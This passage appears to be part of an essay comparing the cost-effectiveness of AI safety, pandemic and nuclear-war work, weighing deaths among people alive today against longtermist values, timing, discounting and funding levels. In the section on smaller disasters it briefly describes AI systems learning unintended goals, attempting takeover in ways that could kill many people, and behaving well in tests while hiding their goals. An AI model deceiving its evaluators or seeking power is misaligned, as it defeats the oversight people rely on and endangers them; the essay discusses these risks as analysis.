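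Preparing to feed people after a nuclear war gains even more. If emergency food supplies saved a tenth of the people who would otherwise die in a full-scale war, they would prevent about 25 million expected deaths. To do as much good for people alive today, AI work would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. A longtermist who thinks those supplies would also prevent a tenth of the existential risk from nuclear war would value them only as much as a cut of 0.01 percentage points in AI risk. The same preparations could help after a smaller nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption.

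These comparisons cover the benefits but not the cost of stockpiles or the difficulty of distributing food during a war. They also don't show that food supplies are better than preventing the war, which would save everyone who would have died in it.

### Refuges and other projects for the far future

Refuges lose the most cost-effectiveness when F falls to zero. In the earlier example, a refuge holds 10,000 people and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening. If the refuge costs $1 billion, it prevents 100 expected deaths at $10 million each. If F is 80 billion, it also saves the equivalent of 800 million future lives, at $1.25 each.

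Some refuges would be even harder to justify to people alive now. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a strongly longtermist government might build self-sustaining colonies underground or in remote places, where residents would be permanently cut off from the rest of the world. Those residents would give up their ordinary lives mainly for people not yet born.

Baum's list of actions that may be justified only by their benefits to the far future includes advanced refuges, aggressive quarantine, giving up a technology, and an extraterrestrial time capsule. We are less sure that giving up a technology belongs on the list. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, giving it up would prevent 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, which could justify a very large economic sacrifice. If the chance is 0.03%, the case for giving it up is far weaker if future generations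 don't count.

The case for work that helps humanity recover after a collapse is more mixed. A store of seeds and tools that feeds millions of survivors in the first year does well whether or not future people count, but an archive that helps their great-grandchildren rebuild industry saves almost nobody alive now.

### Does AI safety also help in smaller disasters?

AI safety work probably also prevents deaths short of extinction, but this benefit is harder to measure. Many AI failures come from a system learning a goal its designers didn't intend. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still ran to the right. The same fault could kill people in a system that runs a power grid, and it could lead to a takeover in a much more capable system. A method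 that reliably prevented the fault would reduce both risks.

Protection against misuse can also prevent disasters short of extinction. If a company stops its model from helping someone make a pathogen, the outbreak it prevents might have killed a thousand people or a billion.

AI systems could also try to take power and fail. Redwood Research notes that failed attempts could kill many people, especially if there were many rogue systems and one of them had something to gain from a pandemic. Some safety work could save those people even if it didn't prevent a later takeover. A longtermist would value that work much less if a takeover followed, because humanity would still have lost control of its future.

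The tournament experts' forecasts of a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction from AI also imply that humanity would survive about three quarters of those catastrophes. In the example, counting smaller disasters could make up for a lower risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction from AI were only 3%, a separate 10% chance of an AI disaster that killed a billion people would raise expected deaths from AI to 340 million, the same as from pandemics.

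But there is stronger evidence that pandemic prevention would bring these benefits, because its methods have already worked against natural outbreaks. The AI failures that Shulman and Thornley describe have done little harm so far, so fixing them has saved few if any lives. The methods that prevent small failures also may not work on a system that behaves well in tests because it is hiding its goals, so an AI safety programme could do a lot to prevent smaller disasters and almost nothing to prevent one caused by such a system.

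### Does a long view have to single out extinction?

With a very large F, the example counts only extinction, because it assumes that humanity eventually recovers from everything else. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question that assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the working paper behind their 2025 chapter. They grant that every generation matters equally and that most people will live in the far future, but they ask whether the population would return to its old path. That depends on how many children the survivors have.

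They consider three models of that choice. In the first, social norms decide how many children people want. Halving the population doesn't change those norms, so the population stays half as large as it would have been.

The second is the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern birth rates. In it, parents want both children and goods for themselves. After a catastrophe that kills workers but leaves factories standing, wages rise. This makes children more affordable, but parents also give up more income for the time they spend raising them. With the model's standard values, the population partly recovers if the catastrophe kills less than about 13% of people. If it kills more than that, the long-run population falls by a larger share than the catastrophe killed. This amplification is greatest when the catastrophe kills about 35%.

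Only the third model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, guarantees recovery. In this model, natural resources limit the population, so each survivor has more resources and families are larger until the population returns to the old limit.

Alexandrie and Eden also distinguish catastrophes that destroy buildings and machines from those that only kill people. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages and the economic reasons for having children wouldn't change, so the first two models imply a population that stays 50% smaller. A pandemic leaves capital intact, so in the Barro-Becker model its long-run effect on population could be proportionally larger or smaller than its death toll.

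Suppose every catastrophe reduces the future population, F, by the same share as the present one. A war that kills 5 billion of 8 billion people then also removes five eighths of F, and a pandemic that kills 1 billion removes one eighth. In our example, AI leads nuclear war by 3.2 to 1 and pandemics by 2.4 to 1 however large F is, even if it is zero. So if populations never recover, a longtermist and someone who counts only the living should rank the three causes the same way by scale.

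There are good reasons to doubt that populations would stay smaller forever. The first model holds only if norms about family size stay the same for as long as humanity lasts, and the second only if economic forces do. Alexandrie and Eden mention that cloning and mind-uploading could change how people reproduce. They also acknowledge that the conditions Malthus described could return. This could happen, for example, if AI makes machine labour and capital grow until they run into limits on energy or land. Someone who puts AI first because they expect it to transform the economy therefore also has a reason to expect populations to recover, and to keep giving extinction special weight.

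The paper also offers a rule for donors. Imagine that governments care only about people now alive and have divided their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each danger does equal good for them. A donor who cares about every generation should then compare dangers by a long-term value ratio:

Long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction scores 1 because it destroys everything in both groups. A catastrophe from which humanity fully recovers scores close to zero, and one that permanently shrinks the population by the share it killed also scores 1. The cost of reducing each danger doesn't affect the comparison, since governments have already adjusted for it.

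Governments haven't done that, and Shulman and Thornley think many of the best opportunities remain unfunded, so differences in cost could easily matter more than this ratio. A donor also can't pay to prevent only pandemics that kill 35% of people, because money for vaccines reduces the risk of pandemics of many sizes, each with its own ratio.

Alexandrie and Eden combine malaria bed nets with a transfer of wealth to show that a donor could do something besides preventing extinction. A net programme saves a life for about $5,000, and another $40,000 gives that person an average share of the world's capital, so that the extra person doesn't lower wages. If the larger population lasts forever, each $100 adds 275 billion future lives, about a thousand times as many as a published estimate for biosecurity spending. They warn against taking the figure literally, because it requires the Barro-Becker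 model to hold indefinitely. Spending the whole $45,000 on nets would save about nine people alive today instead of one.

A disaster could have permanent effects even if the population fully recovered. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values and institutions could become locked in this century, so actions that don't affect existential risk could still shape the far future. Shulman and Thornley make the related point that nuclear war might worsen the societies that go on to shape the future. If so, the 0.1% estimate would understate how much a longtermist should worry about nuclear war.

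## Why do nearer risks count for more?

The example that puts AI ahead of nuclear war by 3.2 to 1 leaves out when each catastrophe would happen. Timing matters because people alive today grow older and die, so a later catastrophe takes fewer years of life from them. Governments also discount later benefits, whoever receives them.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Shulman and Thornley's 80% share, for a catastrophe in 2035 and people alive in 2025, comes from a count of life-years. Thornley worked through the method for a catastrophe in 2033 and people alive in 2023. He started with a projection of the number of Americans of each sex and age group in 2033, then multiplied the size of each group by the years its members could still expect to live. For example, 9.9 million girls aged 10 to 14, with about 70 years left each, account for 694 million life-years.

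The total for all ages is 14.6 billion life-years. Children under ten, none of whom had been born in 2023, account for 3.1 billion of these. Excluding these children leaves 11.5 billion, or 79% of the total.

Those children make up only 12% of the projected population but have 21% of its remaining life-years. The difference affects the money calculation because Shulman and Thornley multiply a benefit based on deaths ($646 billion) by a share based on life-years to get $517 billion. If we count deaths throughout, people already alive receive 88% of the benefit, or about $570 billion.

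### How the weight falls over the century

We extended the calculation to later dates by leaving out everyone under 25 for a catastrophe in 2050, everyone under 50 for 2075, and everyone under 75 for 2100. This assumes that the number of Americans of each age stays as it is in the 2033 projection and that life expectancy doesn't change, so the later figures are only illustrative.

| Year of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Share of victims who were alive in 2025 | Average years they had left | Their share of the life-years lost |
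|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100% | 41 | 100% |
| 2035 | 88% | 37 | 79% |
| 2050 | 71% | 30 | 52% |
| 2075 | 37% | 18 | 17% |
| 2100 | 10% | 8 | 2% |

The last column falls fastest because, as time passes, fewer of today's people are still alive and those who are have less time left. A worldwide curve would differ somewhat, since the world's population is younger than America's but has a shorter life expectancy.

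### The same 10% risk, sooner or later

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people. In one case the risk is spread evenly over the next 15 years, and in the other over a century. We used the American curve for both.

| Loss to people alive today | Risk within 15 years | Risk spread over a century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 730 million | 332 million | 2.2 to 1 |
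| Expected life-years lost | 27.6 billion | 9.5 billion | 2.9 to 1 |
| Life-years, discounted at 2% | 24.1 billion | 6.5 billion | 3.7 to 1 |
| Life-years, discounted at 7% | 17.9 billion | 3.5 billion | 5.1 to 1 |

A longtermist would see little difference between the earlier risk and the later one, but for people alive today the earlier risk is two to five times as bad.

Governments discount future benefits partly because they could invest the money elsewhere, and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. Over ten years, a 7% rate halves the value of a benefit, while ageing and death remove only about a fifth of the remaining life-years of people alive today. At 2%, the two effects are about equal over the first decade. Later in the century, ageing and death matter far more than a 2% discount rate. In 2100, that rate still leaves 23% of a benefit's value, but people alive today would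 have only 2% of those life-years left.

### When each danger might come

Nuclear war is a recurring hazard. A war could start this year or in 2090, and many published estimates give the risk per year. The risk from engineered pandemics may instead rise over time. Shulman and Thornley, citing Ord, note that a significant number of people can already cause a biological catastrophe and that the number will probably grow. If AI gives many more people the necessary skills, much of the increase in risk could come soon.

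The risk from AI may be concentrated around the arrival of systems far more capable than today's. One measure of progress towards them is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers.

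*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements for METR in November. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). If the trend continued, in a little under two years models could finish tasks that take a person a working year.

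Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI that can't tell which research is worth doing would still need people to direct it.

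Some forecasters think this will change very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The forecasts also change quickly. In August, the most bullish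 member of Lifland's group gave only a 50% chance of such an AI researcher before 2029.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these trends exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared projections based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If AI improved as fast at real work as on METR's tests, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay.

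A delay of a few years in AI risk matters less for ranking the causes than this debate might suggest. If the 15 years of AI risk began in 2035 instead of 2025, expected deaths among people alive today would fall from 730 million to about 637 million. Only a delay of several decades would remove most of those expected deaths.

A catastrophe could also come long after the technology that makes it possible. Even in the rapid scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel, half the risk falls between 2050 and 2100.

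### What timing does to the ranking

The next table adds timing to the earlier example and keeps its probabilities and death tolls. In the expert panel's row, a tenth of the AI risk falls before 2030, four tenths between 2030 and 2050, and half between 2050 and 2100.

| Cause | When the risk falls | Expected deaths among people alive today | Expected life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Within 15 years | 730 million | 27.6 billion |
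| AI | As in the expert panel's forecasts | 497 million | 15.6 billion |
| AI | Between 2050 and 2075 | 432 million | 10.8 billion |
| AI | Between 2075 and 2100 | 189 million | 2.7 billion |
| Pandemics | Evenly over a century | 141 million | 4.1 billion |
| Pandemics | Rising steadily from zero over a century | 79 million | 1.8 billion |
| Nuclear war | Evenly over a century | 105 million | 3.0 billion |

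If AI risk comes within the next 15 years, AI's lead over nuclear war grows from 3.2 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If it comes between 2075 and 2100, the lead shrinks to 1.8 to 1 in deaths, and AI drops slightly behind nuclear war in life-years. Pandemics rank second, ahead of nuclear war, if their risk is constant, but fall behind it if their risk starts near zero and rises.

Early timing can also put AI first for someone who thinks the risk is fairly low. Before accounting for timing, a 3% chance of extinction from AI meant 240 million expected deaths, which put AI third. If that 3% risk falls within the next 15 years, the figure is 219 million, well ahead of the other two. If it falls between 2050 and 2075, the figure is 130 million, slightly behind pandemics with a constant risk.

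The discount rate matters most if dangerous AI arrives late. Suppose the 10% AI risk falls between 2050 and 2075, while the risks from pandemics and nuclear war are constant. At a 2% discount rate, people alive today would lose 5.4 billion life-years to AI, 2.8 billion to pandemics and 2.1 billion to nuclear war. At 7%, they would lose 1.5 billion to pandemics and about 1.1 billion to each of the others, so pandemics would come first. A government that restores a 7% rate therefore has a reason to move money away from AI safety if it expects dangerous systems only after 2050. If it expects them in the next few years, it has a reason to favour AI safety more strongly.

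### Work that takes years to pay off

A nearer danger also leaves less time to prevent it. Someone who starts training as a researcher now might need five years to qualify and another five before their work changes how companies build AI. If the AI risk is spread evenly over 15 years, two thirds of it will have passed by then. Only 228 million of the 730 million expected deaths among people alive today, or about 31%, would still be preventable.

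The same ten-year delay reduces the value of nuclear work much less. Because the risk of war is spread over a century, about 77% of the expected deaths, or 81 million, would still lie ahead. AI's lead would fall from 7:1 to less than 3:1. This favours AI work that can help quickly, such as paying people who are already trained, over slower work, such as funding new degrees. A longtermist also has to worry about missing the dangerous years, but doesn't lose anything merely because the beneficiaries have grown older.

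### A bomb with a long timer

If someone planted Lewis's bomb with a thousand-year timer, nobody alive today would be there when it went off. If only people alive now count, its future victims therefore give us no reason to defuse it, which many people would find hard to accept. With a 75-year timer, the bomb would count for about 2% as much as one that kills the same number of people now.

Lewis accepts that views that count only people alive today are especially sensitive to dangers in the near future, and thinks extinction risk is probably lower now than it will be later. That makes reducing it less cost-effective on these views.

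The alternative is to count everyone who will exist anyway, which includes all of the bomb's victims. But it is hard to say who these people are, because almost anything we do changes who is later conceived, as a commenter on Lewis's post pointed out. A large AI safety programme would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Eventually, nearly everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it. The commenter concluded that the view has to be about the size of the population, or about whoever takes each person's place, rather than about particular people.

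A reply in the same discussion agreed that this is hard to solve but gave reasons to try. If each generation looks after only itself, every generation may end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Most people also think it matters how climate policy and town planning affect later residents. According to the reply, people drawn to person-affecting views would generally rather work on these problems than accept that a destructive act becomes harmless if its effects come late enough.

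I think the bomb is a strong objection to the strict view as a complete account of morality, but a weaker one to using that view to test whether AI safety still comes first when the unborn don't count. We can run that test without believing that the unborn don't matter.

If we count everyone who will be alive when a disaster happens, and the population stays at 8 billion, timing no longer affects expected deaths. The totals go back to 800 million for AI, 340 million for pandemics and 253 million for nuclear war. AI comes first even if the danger is decades away. Pandemic work gains the most if pandemic risk is rising, because its total goes from 79 million to 340 million, which moves it from third place to second. Lewis adds that populations are getting older, so each victim of a later catastrophe would lose somewhat fewer years of life, but expects this to make only a modest difference.

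Discounting has its own version of the bomb problem, since at 2% a year, 8 billion deaths a thousand years from now count as about 20 deaths today. Discounting also removes much of the effect of counting the unborn. Suppose a government counts everyone who will be alive when disaster strikes but discounts their deaths at 2% a year. If AI risk falls in the next 15 years, the risk of nuclear war is constant and the risk of pandemics rises, the discounted death totals are 692 million for AI, 110 million for nuclear war and 102 million for pandemics. The three risks rank in the same order when we count only people alive today and don't discount.

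## Which work saves a living person most cheaply?

The last section used totals to compare whole risks, but a donor can pay for only a small reduction in one of them. The largest risk may not be the cheapest to reduce.

GiveWell, which looks for charities that save the most lives per dollar, finds that the best global health charities can prevent a death for a few thousand dollars. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* uses $3,000, and Lifland used $4,500 in 2022. This standard is much harder to meet than a government's. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would prevent deaths worldwide at $80,000 each, which is far less than the $7 million at which a government might value a life but about 18 times Lifland's figure for global health. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* made the same objection to Jones's $10 million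 per life, since the best charities save one for about $5,000.

### What $250 billion of health care would buy

Lewis and Lifland both drew on Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That paper starts from a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century of this protection at about $250 billion. They assumed it would remove only 1% of the risk of extinction from biological weapons, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

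They calculated the cost of a life-year by dividing the $250 billion by N × L × R. N is the expected number of extinctions in a century (a small fraction of one), L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three sources to estimate N, the risk of extinction. The 2008 conference survey gave a 0.05% chance of extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 and a 2% chance from an engineered one. The second estimate started with the chance that research on dangerous flu viruses causes a pandemic, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction. The third extrapolated from the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks. If all future lives count, the survey's 2% figure gives a cost of about 13 cents per life-year. They then discounted future costs and benefits to represent policymakers who care mainly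 about the near term.

| Source of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year, discounted at 1% | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research on dangerous viruses | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

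Rich countries typically accept spending that costs less than $100,000 per healthy year of life gained. The survey's figures fall below that threshold and the others exceed it, so the case for the spending depends on how much we trust an informal conference survey.

Discounting still gives some weight to people not yet born. To count only people alive today, we can spread the survey's 2% risk evenly over the century. In the last section, a 10% risk spread that way took 9.5 billion life-years from people alive today, so a 2% risk would take 1.9 billion. Removing 1% of that risk would save 19 million life-years, at about $13,000 each. That is ten times the lowest figure in the 5% column, but still good value for a rich country's health service.

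A commenter on Lewis's post noticed a larger problem, which is that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's categories leave out everything between disasters that kill up to 100,000 people and extinction. Much of the benefit to people alive today probably lies in that gap. With Ord's 3% risk of extinction, the $250 billion prevents 2.4 million expected deaths, at $104,000 each. Suppose it also prevented a fifth of the billion-death pandemics in our earlier example. That would prevent another 20 million expected deaths and lower the cost to about $11,000 each. But the World Bank's one-fifth is an estimate for ordinary pandemics, and basic health care might do much less against a pathogen that could kill a billion people.

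Some pandemic work may be cheaper still. Figures in a 2022 paper by Bernstein and colleagues on stopping animal diseases from spreading to people imply a cost of less than about $5,350 per life, close to that of GiveWell's best charities. Ben Stewart cited the paper in reply to a forum question, *Papers on the cost effectiveness / ROI of pandemic preparedness interventions?* (freedomandutility, 2023). The measures that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes from this line of research include protecting forests and changing how farmers use land. The estimate doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, but it relies on an assumption about how many outbreaks the measures would stop, which nobody has measured.

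### Why Lewis's figure is too high

Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century from all causes and a project that removes 1% of that risk for $1 billion a year. A simulation gave costs of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200.

The central inputs give a lower figure. A 1% risk per century is 0.01% a year, and 1% of that is one in a million. Multiplied by 247 billion life-years, this saves 247,000 life-years for $1 billion, or about $4,050 each. (Lewis's text mentions a slightly larger reduction that would save 330,000, at about $3,000 each.)

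The mean is probably higher because the simulation averages costs over many possible cases, and a few expensive ones pull the average up. Suppose a project is equally likely to save life-years at $2,000 or $16,000 each. The average cost is $9,000. But $1 billion would save 500,000 life-years in the first case and 62,500 in the second, an average of 281,250, which works out to about $3,600 per life-year. A donor who wants to save as much life as possible should use this second calculation, which makes Lewis's project look more than twice as cost-effective as the headline figure does. The project still costs about $130,000 per death prevented, far more than GiveWell's charities.

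Another commenter on the same post estimated $125 per life for AI safety, a thousandth of Lewis's figure. Both calculations assume the money removes 1% of a risk, but the commenter put the risk at 10% over the next 50 years instead of 1% over a century, which accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of a hundred arises because Lewis's project costs $1 billion every year for a century, while the commenter's costs $1 billion once.

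A third commenter described a model in which 10,000 researchers, each costing £50,000 a year, would cut existential risk from 7% to 6% in ten years. That comes to £2 per year of healthy life. The commenter said the researchers' assumed effect was "just pulled from the air", and thought the true cost should be at least ten to a hundred times higher.

### Lifland's ranking, row by row

AI safety saves a living person most cheaply in Lifland's 2022 estimates, at $375, compared with $1,000 for biosecurity, $1,250 for nuclear work and $4,500 for global health work such as malaria nets. Lifland called the numbers rough and treated even tenfold to hundredfold differences as small because the evidence was so weak. Each estimate also relies on a different kind of guess about what money can achieve.

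The AI row uses an estimate 80,000 Hours had made several years earlier that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed thirty years of spending, or $3 billion, and took Ord's 10% as the total risk. Reducing that risk by 1% prevents 8 million expected deaths, at $375 each. It was unclear whether the 1% was a relative reduction or a percentage point, and Lifland treated it as relative. If it was a percentage point, the cost would be $37.50 per death prevented.

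For biosecurity, Lifland combined Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion with Ord's 3% and got $104,167, but the table lists $1,000. Lifland reasoned that because Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called their estimate conservative, the true cost might be ten to a hundred times lower. Lifland then chose the optimistic end of that range, partly because the same work also prevents smaller pandemics. This hundredfold adjustment, made by judgement, is larger than any difference between the three causes in the table. The smaller pandemics in our example would justify about a tenfold adjustment.

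The nuclear row assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war this century, 5 billion deaths, and a price of $25 billion for removing 1% of the risk. Lifland described nuclear risk as being as tractable as biosecurity, but the biosecurity formula uses $250 billion, ten times as much. The row also combines the chance of any nuclear war, taken from a range of 10% to 85%, with death estimates for a full-scale one. Using Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war raises the cost per life saved from $1,250 to $10,000.

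The next table shows what happens if removing 1% of the risk costs $25 billion in every cause.

| Cause | Expected deaths, from Lifland's inputs | Price of removing 1% of the risk, implied by Lifland's table | Cost per life in Lifland's table | Cost per life if that price is always $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 800 million | $3 billion | $375 | $3,125 |
| Biosecurity | 240 million | $2.4 billion | $1,000 | about $10,400 |
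| Nuclear war | 2 billion | $25 billion | $1,250 | $1,250 |

If each risk cost the same to reduce, nuclear work would go from last to first, at about an eighth of biosecurity's cost per life. Nuclear war had the most expected deaths, and nuclear work came last in Lifland's table only because Lifland assumes its risk is about ten times as expensive to reduce. With Ord's 5%, nuclear work costs $10,000 a life, the same as biosecurity, and AI comes first.

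The price of reducing a risk affects the ranking of the two causes more than the size of the risk does. In Lifland's inputs, expected deaths differ between the causes by a factor of about eight, but the price of removing 1% of the risk differs by a factor of a hundred within biosecurity alone, depending on whether we accept Lifland's adjustment.

These figures don't account for the ageing of today's population. If the AI risk is concentrated in the next 15 years and the biosecurity and nuclear risks are spread evenly over a century, the cost of saving a living person rises from $3,125 to about $3,400 for AI work and by a factor of about 2.4 for the other two. Nuclear work would then cost $3,000 per person saved, only slightly less than AI work, even with the 40% chance of war.

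Lifland's table also had a row for existential risk in general, at $125 to $1,250 a life. Those figures came from a proposal for a fund that would aim to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion. As a commenter pointed out, that reduction is a target. If GiveWell announced that it would fund only charities that save a life for $500, that wouldn't show that any such charities exist.

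### Newer estimates

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, posted in July 2026 but written some years earlier, Nuño Sempere tried to estimate what AI safety work had achieved per dollar. Sempere assessed the whole AI safety community because one researcher's effect on the risk is too small to judge. Sempere guessed that the community had 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for three to seven years on average, and that together they had lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.

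These ranges give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each 0.01 points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that is between about $2 and $1,600 per life. Even the top of the range is less than the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. But Sempere modelled only the good the community might have done and doubted that its overall effect was positive. People close to it had been involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the success of these companies attracted imitators. The estimate is also an average over past work, so it may be a poor guide to what additional money would achieve.

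*Introducing Impact List*, from July 2026, presents a website that ranks philanthropists by how many lives their donations save. The site's creator produced most of the estimates with the help of language models. According to a commenter, the site lists AI safety at $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million cut in existential risk. With 8 billion people at stake, that works out to $150 per life.

The commenter works with ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people if soot or volcanic ash blocks the sun, and argued that its work saves lives about as cheaply. The research group CEARCH had found that policy work on such disasters is around 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, or about $170 a life. This matters for the nuclear ranking because emergency food could prevent famine deaths even if diplomacy fails. CEARCH also treated volcanoes as a bigger danger than nuclear war. If,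 as the commenter says, most analysts think the opposite, the true cost could be lower.

The site's language models gave a higher cost, partly because the site defines a life as 80 healthy years, while GiveWell counts roughly 30 to 37 for each death it prevents. Using 80 more than doubles the cost of a "life" without changing how many people survive. The commenter's objection is sound, but ALLFED has an obvious interest in a low figure. The estimates of $150 for AI and $170 for food are both too uncertain for us to rank one ahead of the other.

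### How quickly do the returns fall?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Lifland that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but that the world would spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. A new donation adds to the end of that spending, where Todd guessed it would do 10 to 100 times less good. That would raise Lifland's $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500. Across most of that range, malaria nets are the better purchase for someone who cares only about people alive today.

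Lifland was less sure, because AI safety was such a young field that there might not have been any easy wins for the first donors. Todd's best guess was logarithmic returns, possibly with increasing returns on the first $100 million. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion does as much good as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to what others already spend.

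We can use this rule to update Lifland's AI estimate. Suppose 80,000 Hours' guess was right for a field that spent $100 million a year, so that another $100 million doubled its budget. Funders now expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Another $100 million a year would add less than 6% to that, or about 0.08 of a doubling, and the cost per life would rise from $375 to about $4,800, roughly the same as in global health.

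The rule assumes that the supply of good projects stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers can now test methods on far more capable AI systems than they could in 2022. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes finding many new projects worth funding, and says that the organisation puts impact ahead of moving money. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors. This is a reason to give sooner, because grant recipients would have time to hire and plan before the new donors' money arrives.

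### Can money reduce the AI risk at all?

Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thought Lifland's estimate for AI was much too optimistic given the projects available to fund. He suggested that donors might need to value future people to prefer AI safety to malaria nets, though AI safety could pass a government's cost-benefit test without counting them. With Lifland's other numbers, malaria nets would come out ahead for people alive today only if removing 1% of the AI risk cost more than $36 billion, 12 times the $3 billion Lifland assumed. That isn't a big change for estimates this uncertain. Muehlhauser's doubts are notable because he helps direct AI grants, and people in that position have more reason to overestimate what the money can do.

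Measurements would help, but they would go out of date quickly. Claire Zabel, who also works at Coefficient Giving, explained in a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that a research method can become popular and fall out of favour within a few years. An election can make an organisation that works with one political party much less useful. GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

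Some of the work may also do harm. The research group Rethink Priorities allowed for this in its 2023 cross-cause model, which compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users give a range of possible values for each input, and the model draws from those ranges 150,000 times. In most draws, a project to reduce existential risk makes no difference, because the catastrophe either happens despite the project or wouldn't have happened anyway. The project prevents an extinction in a few draws and causes one in others. The default settings give AI projects a substantial chance of backfiring.

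When the model includes a long future, its estimate of a project's value switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of draws. This instability comes largely from the huge number of future people, so it should be much milder if we count only people alive today. But the chance of harm still matters. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of reducing the risk and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if it always worked, so a cost of $375 per life saved becomes about $940. If the two chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero.

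Rethink Priorities warns against using the model for definitive comparisons. The model treats every input as independent and can't represent doubts about whether its structure is right. Sempere quotes the model's default settings for a large project as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 points, but the division is wrong. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the cost is $133 million to $333 million per 0.01 points, or about $170 to $420 for each living person the project would be expected to save.

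### Where the money goes now

AI safety funding has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives these totals for its own grants.

| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its $168 million for 2024 is more than the worldwide estimate of a little over $100 million cited in the New York Times column, probably because the two figures use different definitions of AI safety.

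The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, reports that among other large donors, Longview Philanthropy expects to direct about $350 million in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation about $250 million, although the foundation's programme also includes biosecurity. The digest's figures total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder passes money to another. They exclude AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety.

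Even so, the AI safety field is small compared with the AI industry. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

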